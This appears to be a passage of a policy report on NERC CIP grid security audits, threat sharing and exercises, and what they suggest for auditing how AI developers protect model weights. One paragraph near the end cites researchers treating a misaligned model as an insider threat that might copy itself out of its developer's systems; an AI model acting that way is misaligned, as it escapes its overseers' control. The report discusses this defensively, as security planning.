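The 2024 reports are some evidence of good defences, since the companies in them blocked the attempts they noticed. But the reports can't include attempts that succeeded unnoticed.

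The main evidence that attackers are already inside networks and waiting to act is Volt Typhoon. An E-ISAC analyst's briefing in NERC's *Reliability and Security Technical Committee Informational Session* (2024) described break-ins at the office networks of several infrastructure organisations, including some in the energy sector. The idea that attackers are waiting explains the absence of blackouts better than the absence of reports, because a utility that found an intruder in a system covered by the rules would have to report it. To explain the absence of reports, the intruder must also have gone unnoticed or be in an office network outside the rules.

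Under CIP-015, utilities must install network sensors in control centres by October 2028. If reports from control centres then rise while reports from sites without new sensors stay level, utilities were probably missing intruders before. NERC might change the definition of an attempted compromise at about the same time, which would also raise the count. Researchers could avoid this problem by counting only actual compromises.

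Auditors could test for unreported incidents sooner by sampling security alerts from a utility's own records, asking an independent specialist which ones should have gone to the E-ISAC, and checking whether they did. NERC's staff have said that audits uncover companies avoiding reporting incidents, but NERC has not published how many.

### When a higher count is good news

If a group of utilities suffers 100 intrusions in a year, detects 20% of them and reports half of those, it files ten reports, or one for every ten intrusions.

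The utilities then improve their defences, which cuts intrusions to 80, and install sensors that detect 60% of them, or 48. If they still report half of those they detect, they file 24 reports. The number of reports has more than doubled, even though there are fewer intrusions and the utilities can remove far more of the intruders. If they had instead only switched from reporting half of detected intrusions to reporting one in ten, the number of reports would have fallen from ten to two with no gain in security.

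A single utility's count is even less informative. If each intrusion has a 10% chance of leading to a report, a utility that suffered ten intrusions would have about a 35% chance of reporting none. An executive who rewarded staff for a year without reported incidents might be rewarding them for failing to detect intrusions.

### Measures that would show more

NERC does not appear to publish industry-wide figures on how quickly utilities detect intruders, how they perform in break-in tests, or how many known flaws remain in their equipment. Its annual filings sometimes mention detection times. For example, NERC wrote that companies had identified two of the 2023 intrusions within hours. The E-ISAC also has a broader count of incidents than the CIP-008 filings. RTO Insider's *E-ISAC Reports on Cyber, Physical Threats* shows a chart of "grid impacting incidents" by type that E-ISAC leaders presented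 to NERC's trustees.

Time to detection would be easy to collect. The OE-417 form has boxes for when an incident began and ended, but no separate box for when the company discovered it. FERC requires a CIP-008 report to include at least the method of attack, the level of intrusion and the effect, but not the date of discovery.

An average detection time can mislead because it covers only the intruders who were found. Suppose a utility finds three intruders after two, three and four days, an average of three days. If a new sensor then reveals two more who have been inside for 300 and 400 days, the average rises to about 142 days, even though the utility is now safer. NERC would have to publish the number of intruders found and the spread of detection times along with the average.

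Counting uncorrected flaws is useful because it doesn't depend on detecting attackers. The closest public figures are counts of violations. WECC reports that self-reports of CIP violations rose 50% in four years, with a notable upward trend in patch management. But a utility can violate the patching rule just by checking for patches late, even if it leaves no flaw open. A more useful figure would be the share of devices that, 90 days after a fix is released, still have a flaw attackers are known to use. The attacker who changed the firewall rules in 2022 used a known flaw.

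Exercises can show how quickly staff respond to an attack they have been told about, but not whether they would have noticed it themselves. A controlled break-in can test whether they notice. Testers also know how many intrusions they made, so they can calculate the share detected, whereas a count of reported incidents leaves out the total number of intrusions. If testers got into a utility's network 20 times and its staff noticed four of the intrusions, the detection rate in the test would be 20%.

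Even after twenty attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 44%. NERC could narrow that range by combining results from many utilities, which would also let it publish a figure without revealing how any one of them did.

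## Exercises and threat sharing alongside audits

An audit checks a utility's past work against fixed rules. Voluntary programmes warn utilities about recent attacks on others and let staff practise for several control centres failing together, neither of which an audit does. Many of these programmes run through the E-ISAC, NERC's threat-sharing arm.

### What the E-ISAC passes on

NERC has run the E-ISAC since 1999. Ball, who heads the E-ISAC, says it has over 1,900 member and partner organisations, and that the members account for more than 85% of the electricity meters in North America. Members can report what they have seen at any hour, by name or anonymously. Analysts add context to these reports and pass them on.

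Threat sharing can help utilities spot North Korea's fake job applicants. Some members told the E-ISAC that they had received applications from them, and it shared many of the false identities with the industry. A utility that checks its applicants against this information may catch someone whose stolen identity would pass the background check that CIP-004 requires.

Warnings also reach utilities much faster than new standards do. The E-ISAC can send a bulletin and hold an industry-wide call within hours of a major incident. NERC also issues formal alerts, and for some of them it can require companies to report their progress on the recommended measures, though not to carry them out.

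A utility needs some of what the CIP standards require before it can use a threat warning. A utility that deletes its logs after 90 days can't search them for an internet address that hackers used six months ago. One without an accurate inventory may not know whether it owns the firewall described in an alert.

E-ISAC's *Information Sharing Guide* (2026) also describes VISOR, a service that uses public search tools to find a member's internet-facing systems and signs of outdated software or unsafe settings. Its analysts check the findings and suggest repairs, but they don't try to break in and can't see weaknesses behind the firewall.

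The E-ISAC is a division of NERC, which covers its costs through charges spread among electricity users. In July 2026, three groups representing public power and transmission customers asked NERC to tie its spending to measurable performance (American Public Power Association, *Comments on 2027 Business Plan and Budget*, 2026). For the E-ISAC, a count of members or meters measures only its reach. A better measure would be how many utilities found an intruder, or fixed a security flaw in time, because of a warning.

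### The wall between sharing and enforcement

Because a report of a break-in can reveal a violation, the E-ISAC works under a code of conduct that separates it from the enforcement staff of NERC and the Regional Entities. The E-ISAC does not review compliance. Before sharing a report widely, it removes details that identify the member, and it does not disclose the member's name without explicit consent.

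The separation between the E-ISAC and enforcement protects the message a utility sends, but not the underlying facts. If an intruder used an unpatched server, an auditor could still find the missing patch in the utility's records a year later. The utility must also file any incident report that the rules require, whatever it has already shared voluntarily. The E-ISAC guide describes the separation and these remaining duties when it discusses whether sharing will trigger enforcement, but it does not give a plain "no".

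Utilities seem to only partly trust the separation between the E-ISAC and NERC's enforcement staff. The E-ISAC quotes two satisfied members from a 2023 JD Power survey, one of whom called it "the gold standard for information sharing", but it chose the quotations itself and doesn't give the survey's results. Miller and some of the practitioners interviewed by Sahin and colleagues described companies that withhold information out of distrust, but neither source measures how common this is. The E-ISAC could find out with an anonymous survey asking utilities whether they had withheld an incident in the past year, and why.

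### CRISP and what it can see

The Cybersecurity Risk Information Sharing Program (CRISP) is the monitoring programme that Energy Secretary Perry credited with revealing the Russian intrusion at the wind generator. The E-ISAC runs it with the Energy Department. Each participating utility installs a device that collects data about its network traffic. Analysts, with help from the department's national laboratories, search the data for signs of known hacking groups and can draw on intelligence that no utility could get on its own. They report their findings to the utility, and the E-ISAC passes some of them to companies outside the programme.

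CRISP's best published result is its reporting on Volt Typhoon, which began seven months before the public learned of the group. Ball says the reports let the industry take precautions early, but he doesn't say how many utilities had intruders or how many removed them because of the reports. Volt Typhoon entered the Littleton utility four months after the first CRISP reports, and it isn't clear whether Littleton had received any.

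CRISP's participants serve more than 90% of US electricity customers, but they could still be a small share of utilities, because a few large companies can account for most customers. If 50 utilities had 1.8 million customers each and another 1,000 had 10,000 each, a programme that enrolled only the 50 would cover 90% of customers and fewer than 5% of utilities.

Participants pay a fee. The Energy Department has supported smaller utilities, mostly cooperatives and municipal companies, through an extension called CRISP +30, which previously received about $3 million a year. That is about 6% of the $52.8 million that FERC estimates the paperwork under the CIP standards costs each year. Ball asked Congress to keep funding the extension, partly because some of these utilities supply important defence sites in remote areas.

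CRISP's devices monitor IT networks, so they may reveal an intruder who enters through a utility's office computers, as the Russian hackers did. They are not designed to monitor commands between a control-room server and a substation. CIP-015 will require some utilities to monitor that traffic themselves.

### Two days of simulated attack

The E-ISAC runs GridEx, the largest grid security exercise in North America, every two years. GridEx VIII took place on November 18 and 19, 2025, and executives held a separate discussion on November 20. The American Public Power Association (2025) reported that more than 370 organisations took part.

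The scenario was a coordinated attack by a hostile state on the North American power system. RTO Insider's *GridEx VIII Highlighted Areas for Improvement* (2026) mentions a sporting event, drones and military threats. In one part, several drones attacked a nuclear plant's switchyard and a transformer station. The players stayed at their own organisations and received a series of simulated events. A control-room team might learn, for example, that its phones had failed just as a substation stopped responding, and would have to work out whom to tell and how.

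ThreatBeat's *Energy under threat, NERC says* gives three recommendations from the report NERC published on March 2, 2026. Military bases should work with the power industry to understand how much reliable electricity the bases need. In a large emergency, the organisations that oversee wide areas of the grid should be able to stay in contact with the council of chief executives that represents the industry to the government. Federal agencies should tell utilities which anti-drone technology they may legally use.

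The drone recommendation shows that an exercise can find problems an audit can't. Utility Dive reports that federal aviation rules treat a drone much like any other aircraft, so utilities can do little about one until it has landed, and that players noted agencies gave them varying guidance. A utility could comply with every CIP requirement and still have this problem, because only the government can fix it. An executive at a company that sells drone defences says Congress gave state and local police more power to stop drones in December 2025, a month after the exercise.

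The evidence that anyone acts on the recommendations is mixed. Earlier reports had called for more small and medium-sized utilities and more Canadian participants, and SecurityWeek quotes a statement that 2025 brought both, with a 70% rise among the smaller utilities. The underlying numbers are missing, so the rise could be from 10 to 17 or from 100 to 170. Total participation grew by 48% from about 250 organisations in 2023, but Daily Energy Insider's *NERC identifies recommendations, lessons learned GridEx IV grid security exercise* gives about 450 for the fourth exercise, in 2017. Unless NERC changed how it counts, participation has only partly recovered from a decline.

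Communication problems keep recurring in the exercises. After GridEx VII in 2023, the E-ISAC recommended ways to keep voice and data links working and to coordinate better with governments. Manny Cancel, then its head, said some companies had begun to act on the recommendations, according to Daily Energy Insider's *GridEx VII's security exercise shows need for industry and government to talk*. The E-ISAC later helped review the industry's emergency procedures and develop new communication tools, but the report on GridEx VIII again recommended better communication. The remaining gap may be narrower than before, but that would be much easier to judge with a public list of past recommendations showing which have been completed.

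GridEx also overlaps with the audits. Graham (2025) explains in *GridEx VIII* that taking part can help a utility meet the requirement to test its incident response plan, which applies every 15 months under CIP-008 or every 36 months under CIP-003. GridEx runs every 24 months, so a utility under CIP-008 needs another test in between. Graham, who runs security and compliance at a large cooperative, suggests the E-ISAC's "GridEx-in-a-Box", a short version with two ready-made scenarios that a small team can run alone.

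### Live attacks on real defences

GridEx gives its players the attack as part of the script. Only a live attack tests whether they would notice one.

| Method | What happens | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Tabletop exercise | People in a room talk through a scenario | Who decides, and who needs to know |
| GridEx's two-day exercise | Staff at many organisations respond to simulated events | Response plans, and communication between organisations |
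| Live attack | Testers try to break into a real network with the owner's permission | Whether the defences stop the testers, and whether staff notice them |

Utilities can hire a team to carry out a live attack on their systems as a test. The federal cyber agency also runs such tests, including the one FERC cited when it required internal monitoring. The Aurora experiment at Idaho National Laboratory was also a live attack, but it targeted a generator rather than a working utility's defences. There appear to be no industry-wide figures on how many utilities have had a live test or how they performed, whether the tester was the Energy Department, one of its laboratories, the National Guard or a private company.

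Searching for real intruders is safer than staging an attack, and it can also reveal what a utility's own staff have missed. The E-ISAC's analysts search the CRISP data for intruders, and Ball says this has helped to identify gaps. But they can find only what the devices record, so an intruder may be present even when a search finds nothing.

The E-ISAC could add a live test to the next GridEx, in 2027. A month before the exercise, it could send testers into the office networks of 20 volunteer utilities without telling the staff who watch for alerts, then publish only how many of the 20 noticed. The E-ISAC's separation from NERC's enforcement staff would help, although utilities would probably want a written promise that their individual results would stay with the E-ISAC.

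### A sharing law on short extensions

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 limits the liability of companies that share threat data with the government or each other, and exempts that data from public-records requests. Sharing the data also does not waive legal privilege, the right to keep certain legal communications confidential, according to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through January 2026*.

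The law expired on September 30, 2025, and Congress did not revive it until November 12. It lapsed again on January 30, 2026, for four days. The next extension was retroactive to the first expiry date, as *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* explains. That may have helped companies that kept sharing during the lapses, but their lawyers could not have counted on it at the time. Congress has since extended the law until December 11, 2026.

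Much of industry supports a longer renewal. On November 1, 2026, 35 associations asked Congress to keep a provision of the House's defence bill that would extend the law through 2035, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. Riley's *National security depends on reauthorized cyber-threat sharing law* lists the main associations of investor-owned, public and cooperative utilities among the signatories. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that the main obstacle is Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible and insists on a free-speech provision.

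The lapses probably did less harm within the electricity industry than these appeals suggest. Ball told Congress that the law's expiry had no immediate negative effect on the E-ISAC, which has its own confidentiality rules. NERC's *Statement on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2025), issued the day after the first expiry, urged companies to keep sharing information through the E-ISAC. The law matters more when a utility gives data directly to a federal agency.

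The federal side has weakened in other ways. IT-ISAC, the technology industry's sharing centre, has called for a replacement for the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council, a legally protected forum in which companies could advise the government. It also wants a permanent director for the federal cyber agency, which has had only an acting one. CSC 2.0's *2025 Annual Report on Implementation* (2025), which tracks how far a congressional commission's advice has been carried out, judged that the country's ability to defend itself in cyberspace was "stalling and, in several areas, slipping". It is hard to tell how much this affects utilities, but the E-ISAC relies on the agency as a partner, and a utility like Littleton may need a federal warning to learn that it has an intruder.

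### A floor and a defence above it

Threat sharing and exercises probably make a foreign state's work harder, but there isn't enough evidence to say that they make up for what audits miss. Supporters of the present arrangement can argue that audits were never meant to stop a foreign state, and that sharing and exercises do that job. The early reports on Volt Typhoon support them, since no audit is known to have found the group. But CRISP monitors IT networks, GridEx tests the response to an attack that everyone knows about, and nobody has published how many intruders the programmes have helped to remove.

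Small utilities also have difficulty participating. A utility with two security staff may have nobody to read the bulletins, let alone spend two days on an exercise, and it may not be able to afford CRISP. The CIP standards also impose the fewest requirements on small companies, and none on many local distributors, so the utilities with the fewest mandatory protections often have the fewest voluntary ones too. Simplified exercises and subsidised sensors reduce the problem. Sharing an analyst might be a cheaper remedy for some small utilities. One person could read every warning for ten utilities and check all ten networks for the same intruder.

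## What carries over to auditing how AI developers protect model weights

Anyone who copies an AI model's weights can run the model without the company that trained it. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of advanced AI, calls this "functionally equivalent to having trained the model oneself", without spending hundreds of millions of dollars. Developers say they guard their weights, and NERC CIP audits are one of the few long-running examples of outsiders checking security claims across an industry.

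Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, looked for lessons for AI in CIP and in US security rules for nuclear plants, chemical sites, health records, payment cards and government contractors. They found no single best approach, and too little public data on how secure the regulated companies are to say which regime works best. They did not examine the CIP audit record in detail, so most of the specific lessons here for protecting weights are this report's inferences from that record.

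### A theft that leaves everything running

An attacker who causes a blackout disrupts a service that millions of people use. Customers notice at once, and operators can restore power, as they did within four days after the 2003 blackout. Copying a model's weights leaves the original working, so no outage reveals the theft. Even if the developer discovers it the next morning and changes every password, the thief's copy will still work.

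| | Power grid | Model weights |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker needs | To disrupt equipment, often at several sites | One complete copy, from any site |
| Sign that the attack succeeded | An outage | Possibly none |
| Recovery | Operators restore power | Nobody can recall the copy |
| Companies to audit | About 1,500 in the United States | Relatively few |
| Pace | Old equipment stays in service and new standards take years | Several companies are racing to build more capable models |
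| Who needs access | People who operate and maintain equipment | People and software that train, adjust, study or run the model |
| Secrets an auditor may see | Network diagrams and device settings | The same, plus research that rivals would want |

Recovery plans like those CIP-009 requires would do little after a theft of weights, because the theft can't be undone. Monitoring matters most while the thief is still copying the file out of the developer's network. The closest parallel on the grid is the theft of control-system diagrams from utilities' office computers, which caused no outage but couldn't be undone either.

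An audit of weight security would also leave out some of what a rival state might want. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that a model's weights are a single digital object, while the techniques behind the model are spread across code, documents and people's memories. An employee could pass some of them on in a brief conversation.

### A common scale for weight security

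In 2024 Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, published five security levels for model weights, SL1 to SL5. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND report, says the team identified 38 ways to attack and estimated which attackers could manage each, from opportunistic criminals to the best-resourced states. RAND's levels depend on which attackers the defences could stop, which CIP audits do not determine. CIP ratings instead depend on how much harm the loss of a system would do.

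*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft of requirements for SL5, the top security level. SL5 defences should plausibly stop an operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion and a state's infrastructure behind them. The draft comes from a non-profit task force that wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. The requirements concentrate on measures that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings and new chip features. Security officers at Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft but may not endorse all of it.

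If SL5 is still a goal for 2028, developers presumably have not reached it. Their current level of security is hard to determine because they measure themselves in different ways. Mitch and colleagues cite a review of the security frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, which draw on a mix of standards, including RAND's levels. Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* criticises developers for either treating their infrastructure like an ordinary data centre or improvising controls, with no consistent basis for assessing them. It suggests adapting NIST SP 800-53, the US government's general catalogue of security controls, and the SL5 draft does this.

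The draft borrows construction rules from government facilities for secret intelligence, but lets a company's own chief security officer or site manager certify that a facility meets them. This looks risky given the grid's experience. Early CIP rules let utilities decide which of their own assets were critical, and only 31% of companies identified any. An outside assessor would have less reason to certify a facility that falls short.

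Some duties to audit AI developers now exist or are on the way. Illinois's SB 315 provides for independent audits from 2028, California's AB 1405 concerns a registry of AI auditors, and the White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. Whether any of them covers weight security in practice will depend on what auditors must examine. If an auditor only checks whether a developer follows its own policy, a developer with a weak policy on weights will pass easily. A registry helps control who does the audit but doesn't determine what the audit covers.

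*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes requiring companies to tell the government how they protect their weights. Under this proposal, the required protections could become stricter as models become more capable.

### Why NERC is coming to data centres

NERC may soon have authority over some AI data centres, but its concern is their demand for electricity. On July 16, 2026, FERC ordered NERC to write reliability standards for "computational loads", which include AI data centres and cryptocurrency mines. According to POWER Magazine, FERC's chairman said such sites threaten grid stability because they can change their demand almost instantly.

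In July 2024, for example, a fault on a transmission line set off six more, and about 1,500 megawatts of data-centre demand disappeared almost at once. Generators were then producing more power than customers were using, and the grid's frequency briefly rose above its normal 60 hertz. Howland (2026) reports in *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements* that six days after FERC's order, 3,800 megawatts of demand dropped off in Northern Virginia, the largest such loss in the history of PJM, the regional grid operator.

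FERC gave NERC until December 31, 2026, to file the standards and the criteria for registering these sites, and until March 1, 2027, to file a plan for further standards. *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026) reported in October that the standards had passed their final ballot. They would apply to computational loads of at least 50 megawatts that connect at 100 kilovolts or more. NERC submitted a proposal to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). The standards need FERC's approval to become binding.

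National Law Review's *Could Data Centers Become the Next NERC-Regulated Entities?* (2026) notes that this may be the first time FERC has considered making a class of electricity consumers directly subject to reliability standards. Section 215 allows this because it covers users of the bulk-power system, but extending it to the theft of model weights would be much harder.

Grid reliability and weight security plausibly overlap in one place. An intruder who controlled the software that assigns work to an AI data centre's servers could perhaps stop all of that work at once, causing the kind of swing in power demand that worries FERC. NERC would then have a reason to want that software protected, and protecting it might incidentally help protect the weights on the same servers.

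Auditors of weights on rented servers will have to establish who is responsible for them, which is already a problem for the data-centre rules. NERC's August draft split registration between a site's owner and its operator. Ampyx Cyber's *Computational Load Accountability Mapping, Top 10 Questions* adds that a tenant may control the AI work, and that whoever is named on a contract may not be the person who can make a decision or produce the evidence.

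### The servers left off the list

Suppose a developer trains a model on its own computer cluster and rates that cluster critical. It guards the building, approves every account and keeps good logs. It also puts the finished model on 40 inference servers, which run the model to answer customers' requests. A partner company owns these servers, so the developer leaves them out of its inventory.

The 40 servers may be far smaller than the training cluster, but they hold the same weights. CIP usually rates small sites low. That would make no sense for weights, because a thief gains as much from a complete copy stolen from a small site as from one stolen from the largest data centre. The SL5 draft therefore puts every system with direct access to the weights into the same protected enclaves, whether it trains the model or runs it.

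Say the training cluster has a 0.5% chance of losing the weights in a given year, and the partner's servers have a 10% chance. If the risks are independent, the chance of a theft from at least one of them is

1 − (0.995 × 0.90) ≈ 10.5%.

If the developer spends heavily to halve the risk at its own cluster, the total risk falls only to 10.2%. Halving the partner's risk would cut the total to 5.5%. An audit that examined only the training cluster could therefore push the developer to spend its money on the smaller risk.

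| Check | What it would probably reveal | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Document audit of the listed systems | A well-run training cluster | The partner's servers |
| Inventory check that follows the weights | Forty more machines with the same weights | How well the partner defends them, and any copy that left no record |
| Authorised intrusion test of both companies | A way in through the partner, and whether anyone notices | Routes that the testers did not try |

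The document audit would miss any system missing from the developer's records, just as a CIP audit that samples from a utility's own inventory misses any system the inventory omits. A larger sample would not help.

An inventory check would start from the weights. Auditors could check where the finished file went, which machines hold the keys to decrypt it, and which hosting companies the developer pays. They could also search for the file's digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from its contents. This search would find exact copies but miss compressed versions, which have different fingerprints and might work almost as well. The search should include checkpoints, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside assessments of AI companies, defines as snapshots saved during training. A checkpoint from the last day of training may be nearly as valuable as the finished model.

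The intrusion test would show most directly whether someone could take the weights, but only if its scope included the partner. The developer cannot authorise a break-in at a company it does not own, so it would need the partner's consent. The testers should avoid copying the real weights, because that would create another copy to protect. They could instead try to take a dummy file of the same size.

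CIP holds a utility responsible for what its contractors do, and a similar rule could make a developer responsible for every copy of its weights, including those held by partners. The rule would work only if partners had to give auditors access. FERC thought cloud providers were unlikely to let a utility probe their systems, and Morgan Lewis expects NERC's proposed standards for cloud and other outside hosting to affect utilities' contracts with vendors. A developer would do best to secure auditors' access before it sends a partner the weights.

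### Evidence an auditor can measure

An auditor can ask for a written policy, a record that people followed it, or a demonstration that the control works. Grid audits rely mostly on policies and records. Some protections for model weights can be demonstrated, because a thief has to move large files.

The SL5 draft, for example, calls for a physical limit on how fast data can leave an enclave. A thief could copy one terabyte of weights in less than 14 minutes at ten gigabits a second, but would need about 93 days at one megabit a second. An auditor could test such a limit by trying to send data faster than it allows, and two auditors would probably get the same result.

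The draft says the limit would prevent theft even if other measures failed, but this depends on how low the limit is and whether anyone is watching. The hackers in Littleton's network stayed for about 300 days, more than three times as long as the slow copy would take. A developer with many customers also cannot set the limit very low. If 10,000 people each receive 100 characters of text a second, the servers must send about a megabyte a second, and at that rate a thief could copy the terabyte in 12 days.

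The draft's design avoids this second problem by disconnecting the network entirely from the internet and limiting the model to use inside the company. That suits a developer that wants the model mainly for its own research. A company that also sells access to the model would have to keep another copy somewhere less isolated, and auditors would need to find that copy.

AI developers should start monitoring activity inside their networks much sooner than utilities, which will have had more than five years between FERC's order and the first deadline. Developers will probably use AI to sort the alerts, as some utilities plan to. According to an opinion article in Utility Dive, "the model determined it" will not satisfy a CIP auditor who asks why the software ignored an alert. In a weight audit, the auditors could send a harmless transfer that looks suspicious through the system and see how the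 system responds. They would learn more from this test than from an explanation of how the system works.

Unlike utilities, AI developers also face a threat from the model itself. Thiergart and colleagues treat a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developer did not intend, as a kind of insider threat that might try to copy itself out of the developer's systems. They expect defences against state attackers to help, but their first draft has no measures specific to misaligned models.

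### Reports, names and fines

Like grid regulators, AI regulators could forgive minor lapses that a developer catches quickly and reports, such as a researcher copying a checkpoint to an unapproved machine for an hour. But a developer cannot report a theft it has not noticed.

Experience in other industries is a stronger warning against relying on companies to assess themselves. Mitch and colleagues describe how the US health department at first relied mainly on organisations to assess how well they protected patients' records. When it began auditing a sample of them, it found widespread noncompliance. The Defense Department had let contractors attest to their own cybersecurity, and its audits in 2019 found that some lacked multifactor authentication.

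A reporting rule also needs a precise trigger. CIP-008 lets each company decide what counts as an attempted attack, and the industry filed one report in 2025. A rule for weights could instead require a report whenever more than, say, 1% of a protected model's weights reaches a machine not on the approved list. Developers could argue about the percentage while the rule was being written, but afterwards they would have less room to argue that an incident didn't need to be reported.

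Publishing audit findings without names, which partly protected utilities until 2020, would hardly work with so few AI developers. If an auditor reported that one of five developers had failed to secure a partner's servers, anyone who knew which developers used partners could probably guess which one it was. The regulator could publish the security level each developer had reached and keep the weaknesses confidential. A thief could still use the levels to choose a target, so the regulator might have to delay publishing a developer's level until the developer had fixed its worst problems. In the government-run scheme that Mitch and colleagues outline, the regulator would disclose noncompliance publicly.

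The delay could arguably be shorter than the five or ten years that might suit the grid. A substation controller can stay in service for decades, while a newer AI model may soon make an old one less worth stealing. The regulator would have to check that the developer had not carried the same weakness over to the new model.

Fines as large as those electric utilities face would probably have little effect on a large AI developer. A company that takes in $30 billion a year earns the maximum CIP penalty for one day's violation in about 28 minutes, and a 30-day violation would cost it at most 14 hours of revenue. Most of the harm from a theft might also fall on other people, which is one reason Mitch and colleagues think market pressure may be too weak.

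A regulator could threaten to suspend an AI developer more credibly than a utility, because suspending a utility would cut off its customers' electricity. Mitch and colleagues include suspension among the penalties in their government-run scheme. A ban on using one model until the company had secured every copy would cost the company far more than a CIP fine and encourage it to secure the copies quickly. The threat would be less credible if hospitals or the armed forces came to depend on that model.

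### Who would be competent to judge

Practitioners complained that some CIP auditors understood office computers but not the equipment that runs a power plant. Similarly, an auditor who has only seen ordinary data centres might not understand AI chips. For example, Thiergart and colleagues note that on a widely used type of Nvidia chip, the feature that keeps other software out of the chip's memory depends partly on a separate processor. An auditor would have to know this to judge a claim that the chip protects the weights by itself.

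The people who understand such systems have often worked for the companies they would audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests borrowing from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a US body that registers accounting firms, inspects their work and disciplines them. A similar body for AI could have a second team repeat some audits without seeing the first team's findings. No one appears to have published such a test of CIP audits.

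An AI oversight body could also test auditors and their tools on systems with known faults. Researchers tested the scanners used to certify companies that handle payment cards and found that some did not detect known weaknesses consistently, so companies could get a certificate with serious problems unresolved. The oversight body could build a small network, hide ten faults in it, including a forgotten copy of dummy weights, and see how many each audit firm found.

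Even competent auditors would be a security risk, because they would learn where a developer is weakest. To reduce that risk, they could work on the developer's premises, leave their notes there and never have access to the weights. Because there would be few companies to audit, the government could vet every auditor thoroughly, which would be harder to do with the staff of the six Regional Entities that audit utilities.

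### Rules first, tests only, or a tailored assessment

The grid's history gives some support for starting with a minimum set of specific rules. All 22 practitioners in the interview study thought CIP provided baseline security, and the defence contractors without multifactor authentication show that even companies with sensitive work can neglect the basics. A security manager told Mitch and colleagues that the detailed rules for handling classified information were easier to understand and follow because they left little ambiguity. For weights, a short list of rules might require a complete inventory of copies, multifactor authentication, and approval from two people before anyone moves a model.

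Another expert warned that companies could treat the list as a "check-the-box" exercise, which is also a danger with CIP. A list of AI controls could also go out of date faster than CIP's password rule. The US government's cybersecurity guidance for chemical sites went more than a decade without an update.

An audit that has no checklist and tests only whether intruders can get the weights provides limited assurance when they fail. It might still appeal to someone who fears false assurance above all, because a successful break-in is hard to explain away. But if testers make ten independent attempts and fail every time, the true success rate for attackers of their ability could still be as high as about 26%. The developer would also learn little about why the attempts failed, so it might not notice if the control that stopped them later disappeared.

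A third approach is for the government to assess each developer individually. Mitch and colleagues think the small number of companies may make a more tailored approach possible. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), a paper on how to regulate advanced AI, notes that national security experts have knowledge, some of it classified, that would help secure AI. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* expects that companies may need intelligence agencies' support to reach SL4 and SL5.

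But tailored assessments depend heavily on a few skilled officials, and governments do not always retain them. The number of investigators enforcing health-records rules fell by 30% between 2010 and 2023, while incidents and complaints rose. The legal authority for the chemical programme expired in 2023. A government that wanted to use a developer's models might also hesitate to fail that developer.

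Mitch and colleagues give government-enforced standards their highest rating for security and their lowest for limiting the burden on companies. The security rating is a judgement about a scheme that does not exist yet, but it seems reasonable because the scheme combines government audits, inspections and break-in tests, and covers every developer above a risk threshold. The three approaches also conflict less than they appear to, since a short list of rules may be enough to stop ordinary criminals, while only a tailored assessment is likely to reveal much about how well a developer would withstand a foreign state.

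No permitted test can reproduce a state's full effort. Five testers working for four weeks put in 20 person-weeks. The attacker described in the SL5 draft would have 1,000 people working for two years, which is 104,000 person-weeks, or 5,200 times as much. Testers also cannot blackmail an employee or threaten someone's family.

A developer can narrow the gap by giving the testers access that a state might spend years obtaining. It could hand them an employee's laptop and password, or an account at the partner company, and ask how far they can get from there. Government testers could add methods that private firms do not have. Even so, the test would reveal little about the risk from a chip tampered with at the factory, unless the testers were allowed to tamper with one too.
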